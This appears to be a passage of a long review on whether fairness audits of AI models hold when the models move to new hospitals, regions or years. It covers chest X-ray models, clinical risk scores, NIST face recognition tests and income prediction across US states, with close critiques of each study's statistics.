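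Within Boston, ordinary training left a 20-point gap between age groups in the rate of missed cases of enlarged heart, and adversarial training and one of the reweighting methods closed it with a similar AUROC. But among the "no finding" models, those with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups (a correlation of −0.85 for age), as expected from the impossibility results. AuntMinnieEurope reports a similar trade-off in a German pneumonia model, where training designed to reduce sex disparities widened the gap in true positive rate by raising it more for men than for women.

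### Away from Boston

Yang and colleagues then merged the five outside collections and tested, for each task and attribute, whether the models with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps in the merged data. For effusion by age, the correlation between the two sets of gaps was 0.98. For pneumothorax by sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair outside it. Of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive correlation below 0.5. Overall AUROC in Boston correlated strongly with overall AUROC in the merged data for all 16 pairs.

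A fairness gap changes when moving a model to a new hospital affects one group more than another. Yang and colleagues trained a "no finding" model at Stanford, where its false positive rates for women and men were within 0.1 points of each other, and tested it in Boston. The rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. An auditor at Stanford would have had no sign that the rate would rise more for women. Comparing the increases shows which group was affected more, but not why. Patients, images and prevalence all differed significantly between the sites, much as Schrouff and colleagues had found in dermatology.

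### How much the correlations can show

A correlation across models doesn't show how large one model's gap will be at another hospital. Suppose three models have gaps of 2, 4 and 6 points at home, and 12, 14 and 16 points elsewhere. The correlation is perfect, yet all three would fail a 10-point tolerance at the new hospital. If the gaps elsewhere were 3, 2 and 1 points, the correlation would be −1 and all three would pass. The 16 correlations are therefore relevant to a developer choosing between models based on a home audit, but a hospital that has already bought a model needs to know how much that model's gap changed.

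The total of 3,456 models also makes the individual correlations look more certain than they are. A correlation of −0.50 with the reported P value of 0.0044 implies only about 30 data points, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.7 to −0.2. And the points aren't independent, because the models share training images and test patients.

These debates are most often about race, but only Boston and Stanford recorded it. All eight correlations involving race, including the −0.50, therefore compare two American university hospitals, and the study provides no evidence about racial gaps in Alicante or Hanoi.

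The age results have a different weakness, because the sources of the images vary with age. Based on the paper's image counts and age distributions, the NIH collection supplies about 39 percent of the outside images of people aged 18 to 40 and 1 percent of those aged 80 or over, while Alicante supplies about 17 and 47 percent. An age gap in the merged data is therefore partly a gap between the two collections, just as pooling employers can distort a hiring audit.

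Differences in labelling add to the uncertainty. Radiologists labelled the Hanoi images, whereas the Boston labels come from software that reads radiologists' reports. "No finding" means that none of the listed abnormalities is present, so its meaning depends on the list. The label applied to 54 percent of patients in Bethesda and 10 percent at Stanford, and it probably did not mean the same thing in both places. The prevalence of pneumothorax was 4.7 percent in one Bethesda collection and 28.4 percent in the other, and a difference that large within one place probably reflects how people chose and labelled the images. Some of the change in a model's gap may therefore come from a change in what counts as an error.

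Fairness gaps also depend on the decision threshold. For each dataset, Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate. If they also did this for the outside datasets, the test resembles deployment at a hospital that resets the threshold using its own labelled images. A hospital that kept the developer's threshold could see quite different gaps.

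Labels, patient mixes and thresholds change when a model moves to another hospital, so a fairness audit at the original hospital still can't establish that the model will be fair elsewhere. These changes also make it harder to blame the failures on demographic shortcuts in particular.

### Choosing a model for an unknown hospital

A developer usually has to pick a model before seeing any data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for picking a model from Boston data alone. They kept only models with an AUROC within 5 percent of the best ordinary model's, applied each rule and measured the chosen model's fairness gap in each outside collection separately. This gave 42 combinations of collection, task and attribute. The benchmark was an "oracle" that uses the outside data to pick the model with the smallest gap there.

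The best rule was to choose the model whose features were least useful for predicting the patient's group. On average, this came closer to the oracle than choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. Of all the training methods, an adversarial one produced the smallest fairness gaps at other hospitals. As the enlarged-heart example suggests, this may work because a model that can't distinguish old patients from young ones can't apply one hospital's link between age and disease to another hospital's patients.

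Yang and colleagues show the size of the advantage in a chart and otherwise give P values, which are hard to interpret. The P value for the best rule compared with the smallest-gap rule is about 10⁻⁹³. Two sets of 42 results can't produce a P value that small, even if every result in one set is better than every result in the other. It is consistent with a comparison of two sets of 1,000 bootstrap averages, where more resampling would have made it even smaller without adding any patients. If that is the comparison they made, an average for the best rule beat an average for the smallest-gap rule in about 76 percent of random pairs, where 50 percent would mean no difference. That advantage is useful, but it is far from a guarantee that the best rule will do better at any one hospital.

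Some of the 42 results are also very noisy. The Hanoi collection has about 44 images with pneumothorax. If the condition were equally common at every age, only two or three of those images would be of people aged 80 or over, and the age gap would depend on whether the model detected the condition in them. Only eight of the 42 results concern race, and all eight come from Stanford.

Removing demographic information can be the wrong goal. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where sex is a cause of risk and a model that ignored it would perform worse. They also caution that a model may encode information about a group without using it.

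### Foundation models

Yang and colleagues trained a separate network for each task. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large general-purpose network trained on very many images, and add a small classifier for each disease. Fairness problems appeared early in such models. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray model analysis reveals race and sex bias* describes a study that found that Google's foundation model for chest X-rays performed unevenly by race and sex.

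A more recent test casts doubt on the link between demographic encoding and unfairness. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) attached different classifiers to Rad-DINO, a chest X-ray foundation model, and trained them on the Boston images to recognise eight conditions. The most complex classifier was the most accurate on all eight. It also held the most information about race, with an AUROC of about 0.945 for predicting race, but its performance gaps between subgroups were larger than a simple classifier's on some conditions and smaller on others. A version that used only the network's early layers held the least information about race of the four layer combinations tested, but had some of the largest gaps.

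This qualifies the 2024 finding without overturning it, because the two teams measured different gaps. Gupta and colleagues compared AUROC, which depends only on how a model ranks patients within a group. A shortcut that raises every older patient's score by the same amount doesn't affect that ranking, but it changes which patients cross the threshold, and therefore the error rates that Yang and colleagues measured. Gupta and colleagues also tested only in Boston, so their results don't show whether models with less demographic encoding transfer better to other hospitals.

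Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) examined the difference between ranking and error rates in a much larger study, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They built 133 models from 13 public encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Of the 133 models, 117 read chest X-rays. Each model used one threshold for everyone, set to catch 80 percent of cases in validation data pooled from several hospitals. The table gives results for race.

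| Test patients | Models with a significant AUROC gap | Models with a significant false positive gap | Median false positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals pooled | 40 of 117 | 117 of 117 | 21 points |
| Boston only | 0 of 117 | 107 of 117 | 12 points |
| Stanford only | 0 of 117 | 54 of 117 | 6 points |

Pooling the hospitals' data exaggerated the gaps because the racial groups came from different hospitals. One pneumothorax model raised false alarms on 34 percent of Asian patients' X-rays and 11 percent of Hispanic patients'. Every Hispanic test patient was from Boston and most of the Asian patients were from Stanford, so differences between the hospitals could explain much of that gap. Gaps remained within each hospital, though, and the typical gap was twice as large in Boston as at Stanford. Both hospitals had supplied training images, so gaps can differ even between hospitals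 whose images were used to train the model.

Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that racial gaps within a hospital arise at the shared threshold and that developers should check that threshold for each group before retraining a model. The evidence is good but has limits. In Boston, an AUROC gap typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, so the tests could have missed clinically important gaps. Age was different because 64 of the 117 models also ranked patients significantly less well in some age groups than in others, which a new threshold can't fix. The racial pattern held in another 299 models, some built on encoders pretrained on racially balanced data and some on an encoder with random weights, so biased pretraining is unlikely to be the main cause.

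The result also supports a warning in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) that similar AUROCs can hide important gaps at the threshold a clinic uses. An audit that reported only AUROC by race would have found no significant racial difference at either hospital.

Many audits also overstate their precision by counting images as if each came from a different person. Lotfinia and colleagues resampled patients, keeping each patient's images together, and found that the gap in false positive rates expected by chance was typically about twice as large as when they treated every image as independent.

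In brain imaging, a model's performance may depend more on the scanner than on patient demographics. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports mostly small differences in AUROC by age, sex and race for a new foundation model, but larger ones between scanner manufacturers on two common types of MRI scan. Most of the pretraining images came from Siemens scanners. The paper attributes the gaps to realistic variety in the data "rather than systematic model failure", but they could still affect a hospital that uses another make.

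Foundation models also make the 2024 test harder to repeat. Rad-DINO's pretraining data included images from Boston, Stanford, Bethesda and Alicante. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the files and found that this data contained 91 percent of their chest X-ray test images, without the labels. For a model like this, most of the well-known public collections no longer count as data from outside hospitals.

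### How often anyone checks

Most imaging products reach the market without published evidence of this kind. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, searched for studies that validated commercial radiology products, up to November 2024. According to Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), only 77 of the 545 studies gave both the patients' demographics and results by subgroup. Those 77 studies covered 52 of 252 products, and such reporting had not become more common over time. Small samples limit even the studies that compare subgroups. Among datasets used to validate tuberculosis detectors, 67 percent were at risk of being too small to compare men with women.

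*Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Günalp, 2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that recognise standard views in pregnancy scans. Twenty-seven of the studies (35 percent) tested the model at a centre that had supplied no training data, and accuracy there fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Eleven (14 percent) compared performance across groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five points. If testing at a new centre and comparing groups were unrelated, only about four of the 78 studies would have done both. The field is narrow, and the review left out studies that didn't examine explanations or uncertainty, so these rates may not hold for medical imaging in general. A smaller and less careful review, *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical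 imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. Of its 24 studies, three examined fairness, and most of the others tested their models only on data from the original source.

Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI and relied on the developer's own assessment. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined the package inserts of 20 products approved in Japan and found no results by age, sex, ethnicity or individual hospital. Three inserts gave results by scanner manufacturer. One of these products, a lung nodule detector, found 65 percent of nodules on GE scanners and 69 percent on Canon scanners, with 1.3 to 2.0 false alarms per patient, depending on the manufacturer.

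## Clinical risk models across hospitals and over the years

The Boston intensive care model ranked patients less accurately in Bern, at Stanford and at 208 other US hospitals, but its developers reported results by race only for Boston. Studies of similar models have measured gaps between groups when the models were used at other hospitals or over several years. These models predict events such as death or readmission from patients' records, so their labels depend less on one reader's judgement than chest X-ray labels do.

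### Ten hospitals and four regions

In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) trained a separate model at each of ten US hospitals and tested it at the others. The records came from eICU, a public database of intensive care stays in 2014 and 2015. Each model was a logistic regression that predicted death in hospital from 14 variables from the first 24 hours: the patient's age, whether the stay was for elective surgery, and 12 vital signs and laboratory results. Singh and colleagues used 1,631 patients from each hospital so that no model had more data than another, and repeated the analysis on 100 random draws. They then grouped all 179 hospitals in their data into four regions and repeated the test with 5,000 patients from each region.

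The racial gap compares Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, combined into one group, with everyone else. It is the difference between the two groups in the share of deaths the model missed, with the threshold set at the test hospital's own death rate. The table gives the median size of each result, with the interquartile range in brackets.

| | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.801 (0.778 to 0.832) | 0.804 (0.795 to 0.813) |
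| Calibration slope | 0.853 (0.725 to 0.983) | 0.968 (0.904 to 1.018) |
| Racial gap in missed deaths | 9.3 points (4.6 to 16.8) | 4.0 points (1.8 to 7.4) |
| Racial gap in calibration slope | 0.159 (0.076 to 0.293) | 0.104 (0.050 to 0.167) |

A calibration slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme. With a slope of 0.85 and no other error, 13 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 10 percent die, as do 87 percent of those with a predicted risk of 90 percent.

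Some models missed more deaths in the minority group and others missed more in the majority. The racial gaps also varied differently from AUROC and calibration, so a hospital could not have predicted them from the usual accuracy checks. Singh and colleagues found similar instability when they grouped hospitals by region, number of beds and teaching status. They conclude that fairness needs its own audit at each new site.

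Chance could explain much of this. Suppose 20 percent of a test hospital's 1,631 patients belong to the minority group and 6 percent of each group die. The gap then depends on about 20 minority deaths and 78 others. Even if the model misses 30 percent of deaths in both groups, the median measured gap across samples will be 7.7 points. With 5,000 patients, it will be 4.5 points. The medians in the study were 9.3 and 4.0. One hospital had only 74 minority patients, of whom perhaps four or five died.

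Singh and colleagues write that pooling by region did not ease the racial disparities, but the median gap more than halved, roughly as expected from larger samples. When they moved a model from the Midwest to the West, the gap was 6.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from −7.7 to 17.4. Noise this large would also hide any link between fairness and accuracy, because AUROC is calculated from all the patients and the gap from a few dozen deaths.

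There are also signs of real differences, since the distribution of patients' data differed significantly between every pair of hospitals. A causal search algorithm linked race directly to nine of the 14 inputs, and linked four of those nine directly to the hospital as well. The same reading may therefore mean something different for the two groups at different hospitals. The analysis can't establish whether the patients or the hospitals' practices explain these differences. Schrouff and colleagues took up that question with another intensive care model.

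In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested whether a hospital could make its model fairer by also training it on other hospitals' patients. Using 12 hospitals from the same database, they trained each model on 1,000 patients from one hospital and then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, every addition improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly every addition reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". At a second hospital, accuracy rose overall and for White patients but sometimes fell for Black patients, even when the new patients came from the same hospital. Neither a group's share of the added data, nor its number of patients, nor their similarity to the patients at the test hospital predicted whether the group would benefit.

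The declines after adding patients from the same hospital suggest that chance also affected these results, since those patients introduced no distribution shift. Each test used 400 patients, so if a group makes up a tenth of them, one more mistake lowers its accuracy by 2.5 points.

### From Stanford to the veterans' health system

In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) tested a model from Stanford in the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which serves former members of the US armed forces. The model predicts prolonged opioid use, meaning a new opioid prescription between 90 and 180 days after surgery. Prolonged use occurred in 14.7 percent of 41,929 patients at Stanford and 34.3 percent of 397,150 in the VHA.

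At Stanford, the model ranked patients about equally well in every subgroup. In the VHA, its overall AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.70, and some subgroups differed significantly. AUROC was 0.68 for Hispanic patients and 0.70 for others, and 0.69 for patients with severe additional illnesses and 0.71 for those with mild ones. The largest difference was between "opioid-exposed" patients, at 0.63, and the rest, at 0.68. Patients counted as opioid-exposed if they had an opioid prescription in the year before surgery, excluding the last 30 days. Both figures are below the overall 0.70, which also measures how well the model ranks patients in one group against patients in the other.

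The smaller differences may have existed at Stanford too without being detected. The VHA test had 397,150 patients, 48 times as many as Stanford's 8,301, so its margins of error are about seven times narrower. A test of that size can clearly detect a difference of 0.02 that a test the size of Stanford's can miss.

Naderalvojoud and colleagues then retrained the model on VHA records, and its AUROC rose to 0.82. It still performed worse for opioid-exposed patients than for others, and worse for patients with more than mild additional illnesses. The paper's discussion also lists Hispanic patients among the groups for whom performance remained worse. Before retraining, XGBoost, a more flexible algorithm, also performed worse for exposed patients, by a similar margin. Compared with the original model, it had wider performance gaps by gender and obesity but narrower ones by ethnicity and depression.

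The deficit for exposed patients is therefore probably due more to the case mix than to the Stanford data. Earlier opioid use is a strong warning sign, but everyone in this group has it, so the model has less information to tell these patients apart.

The paper attributes much of the lost performance to higher prevalence, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Asiaee and Aryan proved that a change in prevalence alone doesn't change each group's AUROC. The large gain from retraining suggests that the same record entries had different implications in the two systems, although the VHA's larger training set, with more than nine times as many patients, may also have contributed.

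Naderalvojoud and colleagues added decision curve analysis, which compares acting on the model's advice with treating everyone and treating no one. For *n* patients and a decision threshold *t*,

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{n}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A doctor who intervenes whenever the risk exceeds 20 percent accepts up to four unnecessary interventions for each useful one, and so treats the harm of a false positive as a quarter of the benefit of a true positive. Suppose a model with fixed error rates screens 1,000 patients in each of two populations, with prevalences close to those at Stanford and in the VHA.

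| | Prevalence 15% | Prevalence 34% |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 100 of 150 | 227 of 340 |
| False positives | 200 of 850 | 155 of 660 |
| Net benefit of the model | 0.050 | 0.188 |
| Net benefit of treating everyone | −0.063 | 0.175 |

Treating no one has a net benefit of zero. In the first population, the model improves on the best alternative by the equivalent of 50 extra true positives per 1,000 patients. In the second, it improves by only 13 because treating everyone works nearly as well as the model, but an equalized odds audit would show no change between the two populations.

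The model was more useful than either alternative at thresholds from 10 to 50 percent at Stanford, 20 to 60 percent in the VHA and 10 to 80 percent after retraining. For opioid-exposed patients, the benefit was smaller and the useful thresholds were higher. A clinic that intervenes at a fairly low risk might therefore gain little from using the model for these patients, and comparing AUROCs would not reveal this.

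Part of the rise in thresholds that Naderalvojoud and colleagues treat as a fairness problem comes from higher prevalence and would occur with any model. Treating everyone has zero net benefit exactly when the threshold equals the prevalence. For exposed patients, this point rose from about 20 percent at Stanford to about 50 percent in the VHA.

### Results that carried over

A gap between groups can also run in the same direction in different health systems. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease without using race. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, tested them on 542,848 members of Kaiser Permanente in Southern California. The basic equation predicted 18 percent too many events for Asian patients and 16 percent too few for White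 patients. If those errors applied at every level of risk, an Asian and a White patient with the same true risk of 7 percent would receive estimates of 8.3 and 5.9 percent. A doctor who prescribes a drug when estimated risk is above 7.5 percent would treat only the Asian patient.

Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, found errors in the same direction among 361,778 patients of Sutter Health in Northern California. The slope of observed against predicted risk was 0.84 for Asian patients, which they interpreted as overprediction, and 1.18 for White patients, which they interpreted as underprediction. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the same pattern in two large samples. Checking only how well the equations ranked patients would not have revealed the problem at Kaiser, where the C index, a version of AUROC for events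 over time, was 0.773 for Asian patients and 0.764 for White patients.

The size of the error was less consistent between Kaiser and Sutter. For Filipino patients, the ratio of predicted to observed events was 1.06 at Kaiser and at least 1.23 at Sutter. For Chinese patients, it was 1.29 and 1.54. The studies counted events differently, and Sutter's excluded nearly half of otherwise eligible patients because their records were incomplete, so differences between the patients may not explain the gap. The apparent error also depends on the measure used. Among Asian Indian patients at Sutter, the slope was a nearly perfect 0.99, even though the equation predicted at least 23 percent too many events.

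A fuller version of the equation can add blood sugar, a kidney test and neighbourhood deprivation. At Kaiser, this version almost removed the error for Asian patients, with a ratio of 0.96, but the ratio for White patients fell to 0.63. An auditor who looked only at Asian patients would see an improvement and miss that the relative gap between the two groups grew from about 1.4 to 1.5. Most patients had no result for the blood sugar or kidney test, which may explain part of the change.

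Other reports of fairness in new patients have less support. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.82 to 0.84 for both sexes and no significant drop across major racial categories, though one of the tests included few Hispanic patients. The paper concludes that the model does not systematically overestimate women's risk, but AUROC can't support that conclusion because it measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk.

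*P-WIN deployment* (2026) calls an alert system for a children's intensive care unit fair because no difference between groups was statistically significant. The system caught 83 percent of critical deteriorations among White patients and 57 percent among Black patients, a difference with a P value of 0.07. The confidence interval for Black patients runs from 33 to 81 percent, which implies only about 16 deteriorations in that group, too few to establish whether the system is fair.

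*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026) found that a lung cancer model's true positive rate for one outcome was 96 percent at one centre and 63 percent at another, with no significant difference between men and women. The paper's classification models also performed equally by race and sex on patients from outside the original data. An audit by sex alone would have missed the variation between centres.

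### Ten years after training

A gap between groups can change over time even if a model stays in use at the same hospitals. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied 1,739,666 operations at veterans' hospitals across the US. They trained three random forest models on 2013 data to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The inputs followed a widely used surgical risk calculator and did not include race. They checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men.

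The first audit used the held-out fifth of the 2013 cases. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals.

| Gap in 2013 | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, Black minus White | 5.4 (−5.1 to 15.6) | 2.0 (−2.4 to 6.1) | 3.4 (−5.2 to 11.4) |
| Specificity, Black minus White | 2.0 (0.7 to 3.1) | −0.8 (−2.2 to 0.6) | 1.2 (0.2 to 2.3) |
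| True positive rate, women minus men | 8.6 (−22.5 to 21.5) | −13.8 (−22.2 to −7.3) | −17.9 (−34.4 to −1.4) |
| Specificity, women minus men | 12.5 (11.2 to 13.8) | 11.4 (9.7 to 13.1) | 9.3 (8.1 to 10.5) |

The intervals for women's true positive rates are wide because the test data included only about 2,600 women. At the overall death rate, fewer than 30 of them would have died, and women's rate was lower. AUROC did not differ significantly by race or sex. All three outcomes were less common in women, so using the same threshold for both sexes would tend to give women lower true and false positive rates than men.

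Davis and colleagues followed two versions of each model, one of which they left unchanged. For the other, they used a statistical alarm to monitor calibration in the whole population, and when calibration worsened, they adjusted the risk figures for everyone. They adjusted the death model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

| Gap | Without updates | With updates |
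|---|---|---|
| Specificity by race, pneumonia | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Specificity by sex, readmission | Widened | Returned to about its 2013 level |
| Specificity by sex, death | Widened | Widened less |
| Specificity by sex, pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Calibration error by sex, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stayed stable, and was larger in later years than without updates |

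The racial gaps in the readmission model stayed broadly stable, although its overall performance declined the most.

In the last row of the table, the pneumonia model's calibration without updates stayed stable for women but deteriorated for men, which narrowed the gap between them. The updates helped men more than women, which restored the gap. An auditor who judged the updates by the gap alone would prefer the model without them, even though it was less well calibrated for men and no better calibrated for women.

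Accuracy gaps changed in the same way as specificity gaps, but they add little independent evidence because, when 1 percent of patients die, accuracy is a weighted average of specificity (99 percent) and the true positive rate (1 percent). The clearest drift is therefore in false alarms, and it reveals little about whether the models missed more deaths or pneumonia cases in one group. According to the paper's discussion section, the updates reduced the accuracy gap by sex in the pneumonia model, but the statistical test found no such effect (P = 0.73 to 0.75).

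Updating can change error rates without improving the model's ability to rank patients. Readmissions fell from 9.3 percent of cases in 2013 to 7.3 percent in 2023. Suppose an update corrects for this by multiplying every patient's predicted odds by 0.77. The readmission threshold was 8.8 percent, so a patient would now need an original score of about 11.2 percent to cross it. The model would raise fewer false alarms and miss more readmissions, as if the hospital had raised the threshold. In the study, updates to the readmission model restored its accuracy, but its true positive rate fell below the 2013 level. Each group's error rates change according to how many of its members have scores between the old and new cutoffs, so the same correction can widen one gap between groups and narrow another.

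The drift probably reflects changes in the patients or their records, since the original models stayed fixed. Heart failure appeared in the records of 9.9 percent of patients in 2013 and 12.3 percent in later years, and kidney failure rose from 11.5 to 14.6 percent, even as readmissions fell. A fixed model that assigns higher risk to patients with these diagnoses would raise more false alarms. Patients may have been sicker, or hospitals may have recorded more of their illnesses, but the study doesn't distinguish the two. Women's share of operations also rose from 7.6 to 11.5 percent, so the women having surgery in 2023 may have differed from those in 2013.

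The widening specificity gaps between women and men are unlikely to be due to chance, since they appeared in all three original models with P values below 0.01. The racial gap in the pneumonia model is less certain. With nine measures, three outcomes, two comparisons and two versions of each model, there could be more than 100 tests for a trend, and about one would be significant at the 1 percent level by chance. Davis and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing and call their study exploratory.

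Even this many operations were too few to audit every group. Native American patients had about 290 operations in a typical quarter, with only about three deaths expected at the overall death rate.

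## Face recognition, public services and language models in new settings

In the clinical studies, the gap between two groups often changed when a model moved to another hospital, but many tests included too few patients to measure the change well. Face recognition has had much larger tests. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people.

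### Faces from different regions

A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. A false match links two different people and might let an impostor travel on someone else's passport. A false non-match fails to link two photographs of one person and might delay a traveller at the gate.

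Grother and colleagues set each algorithm's threshold on US police photographs, so that about 1 in 33,000 pairs of different people would falsely match. They then used that threshold for everyone, as most real systems do, when comparing 195 billion pairs of photographs of people born in 24 countries. For many algorithms, the false match rate stayed close to the target among Eastern Europeans, but it was often 10 to 100 times higher among people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia. False non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of three.

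Several algorithms from China had little or no such gap for East Asian faces. The table gives the false match rates of two algorithms, the study's reference algorithm from Imperial College London and one from the Shanghai company Yitu, for pairs of men aged 35 to 50 from the same country.

| Both men born in | Imperial College | Yitu |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| China | 1 in 980 | 1 in 34,000 |
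| Vietnam | 1 in 680 | 1 in 9,100 |
| Japan | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 7,200 |
| Nigeria | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 9,100 |

Yitu's rate was about 35 times lower than the reference algorithm's for Chinese men, 13 times lower for Vietnamese men and 6 times lower for Japanese men. The improvement was largest for the people Yitu had most likely trained on, since the company had said in 2017 that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals.

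That suggests an effect of training data but doesn't prove one. Yitu's rate was also four times lower for Nigerian men, which photographs of Chinese people are unlikely to explain, so part of the difference may come from a better algorithm. Algorithms from other Chinese developers, including Sensetime and Deepglint, still had high false match rates across East Asia, and the few from India and Bangladesh had no corresponding advantage on South Asian faces. These exceptions don't rule out an effect of training data, because a developer's location is only a rough guide to the data it uses. A company in China may train mostly on Western faces. Grother and colleagues tested finished algorithms and did not try to establish causes, which would require training the same algorithm on different mixtures of faces.

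IBM reported a tenfold drop in errors for darker-skinned women after it retrained a face analysis model on more diverse images, as *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) recounts. The figure is IBM's own, and the model guessed people's sex rather than matching identities.

The same algorithm can produce different results depending on the choice of test photographs. Tests have often paired people at random, which mostly compares faces of different ages, sexes and origins, but a real impostor would choose a document belonging to someone similar. When Grother and colleagues paired people of the same age, sex and country, false match rates rose more than tenfold within each country.

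Which groups had the most false non-matches also depended on the photographs. Black people had the lowest rate in US police photographs, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest in border-crossing photographs. Grother and colleagues attribute the difference to image quality, because police use a standard set-up and border staff have to work quickly. The two sets also contain different people, and the time between photographs may have affected the police results. Still, an audit on police photographs would have misled a border agency about which travellers its system would most often fail to recognise.

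### Current results and the effect of the gallery

Recent algorithms make far fewer errors overall, but large regional differences remain in at least some of them. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, Grother (2026) showed that one algorithm's false match rates for men aged 20 to 35, at a single worldwide threshold, were 1 in 24,000 for Polish men, 1 in 1,550 for Ghanaian men and 1 in 1,600 for Vietnamese men. The algorithm's developer, Innovatrics, submitted earlier versions for the 2019 study. NIST's page on these tests, *FRTE Demographics*, says that too few training images of a group can cause such differences.

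Police and shops often search for a face in a whole database, called a gallery. The chance of a false alarm then depends on who is in the gallery as well as on the algorithm. If each comparison with a similar-looking person has a false match rate *f*, and the gallery contains *n* such people, a simple model gives

$$\text{false alarm rate}=1-(1-f)^n$$

Suppose the false match rate per comparison, *f*, is 1 in 100,000 within both group A and group B, and false matches between the groups never happen. In a gallery with 50,000 people from A and 5,000 from B, a search for someone who isn't enrolled produces a false alarm 39 percent of the time if the person is from A and 5 percent if the person is from B. Reversing the gallery numbers reverses the gap, even though the algorithm and the people passing the camera stay the same.

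NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, warns that its false alarm rates don't carry over to other galleries, because the rates depend on how many people from each group a gallery holds. The rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for East European women with one algorithm, while rates among women differed by no more than a factor of three with another. The test gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. If false alarms rise in proportion to the number of people from the same group, those numbers could explain a factor of about three, so most of the 200-fold difference probably comes from the algorithm. This calculation doesn't apply to some algorithms, which search a gallery without making separate comparisons.

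### Income predictions in fifty states

Ding and colleagues tested whether a model adjusted for fairness in one US state remained fair in the others. They built their dataset to replace Adult, which hundreds of fairness papers had used even though it came from a single 1994 survey. The new dataset has about 1.66 million records from the 2018 American Community Survey, a mandatory government household survey. The model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age and education.

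Ding and colleagues trained a model in one state and set a separate threshold for each racial group so that it predicted high incomes at the same rate in every group, a criterion called demographic parity. They then tested the model in the other 49 states. Accuracy and the demographic parity gap varied substantially from state to state and could rise or fall, and a model that met the criterion in the state where it was trained could fail it elsewhere.

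An invented example shows how the adjustment itself can create a gap. In the first state, half of White workers and a quarter of Black workers are graduates. The adjusted model predicts a high income for 60 percent of White graduates and 20 percent of other White workers, and for 85 percent of Black graduates and 25 percent of other Black workers, which works out to 40 percent of each group. In a second state, 40 percent of each group are graduates, and the same model predicts a high income for 36 percent of White workers and 49 percent of Black workers. The gap appears because the thresholds compensate for a difference in education that doesn't exist in the second state.

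The effect of fairness adjustments also varied from state to state when Ding and colleagues trained and tested models in the same state. Setting thresholds by group lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent in some states and by nearly 5 percent in others. A second method, which learns a new representation of each person's data, reduced the gap between groups by 10 percent in some states and hardly at all in others.

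Someone therefore has to decide whether to adjust one national model or a separate model for each state. The table compares the two approaches for the country as a whole. The gap is the share of White people predicted to have a high income minus the share of Black people predicted to have one.

| | National: accuracy | National: gap | By state: accuracy | By state: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
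| Relearned representation | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Thresholds by group | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Adjusting by state gave better accuracy with both methods. The single model may still have had gaps in individual states despite its national gap of only 0.3 points, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel, much as pooling hid the gaps at individual positions in the pymetrics data. Ding and colleagues had removed the gap within each state, but a national gap of −0.6 points remained, possibly because Black and White Americans are distributed differently across states.

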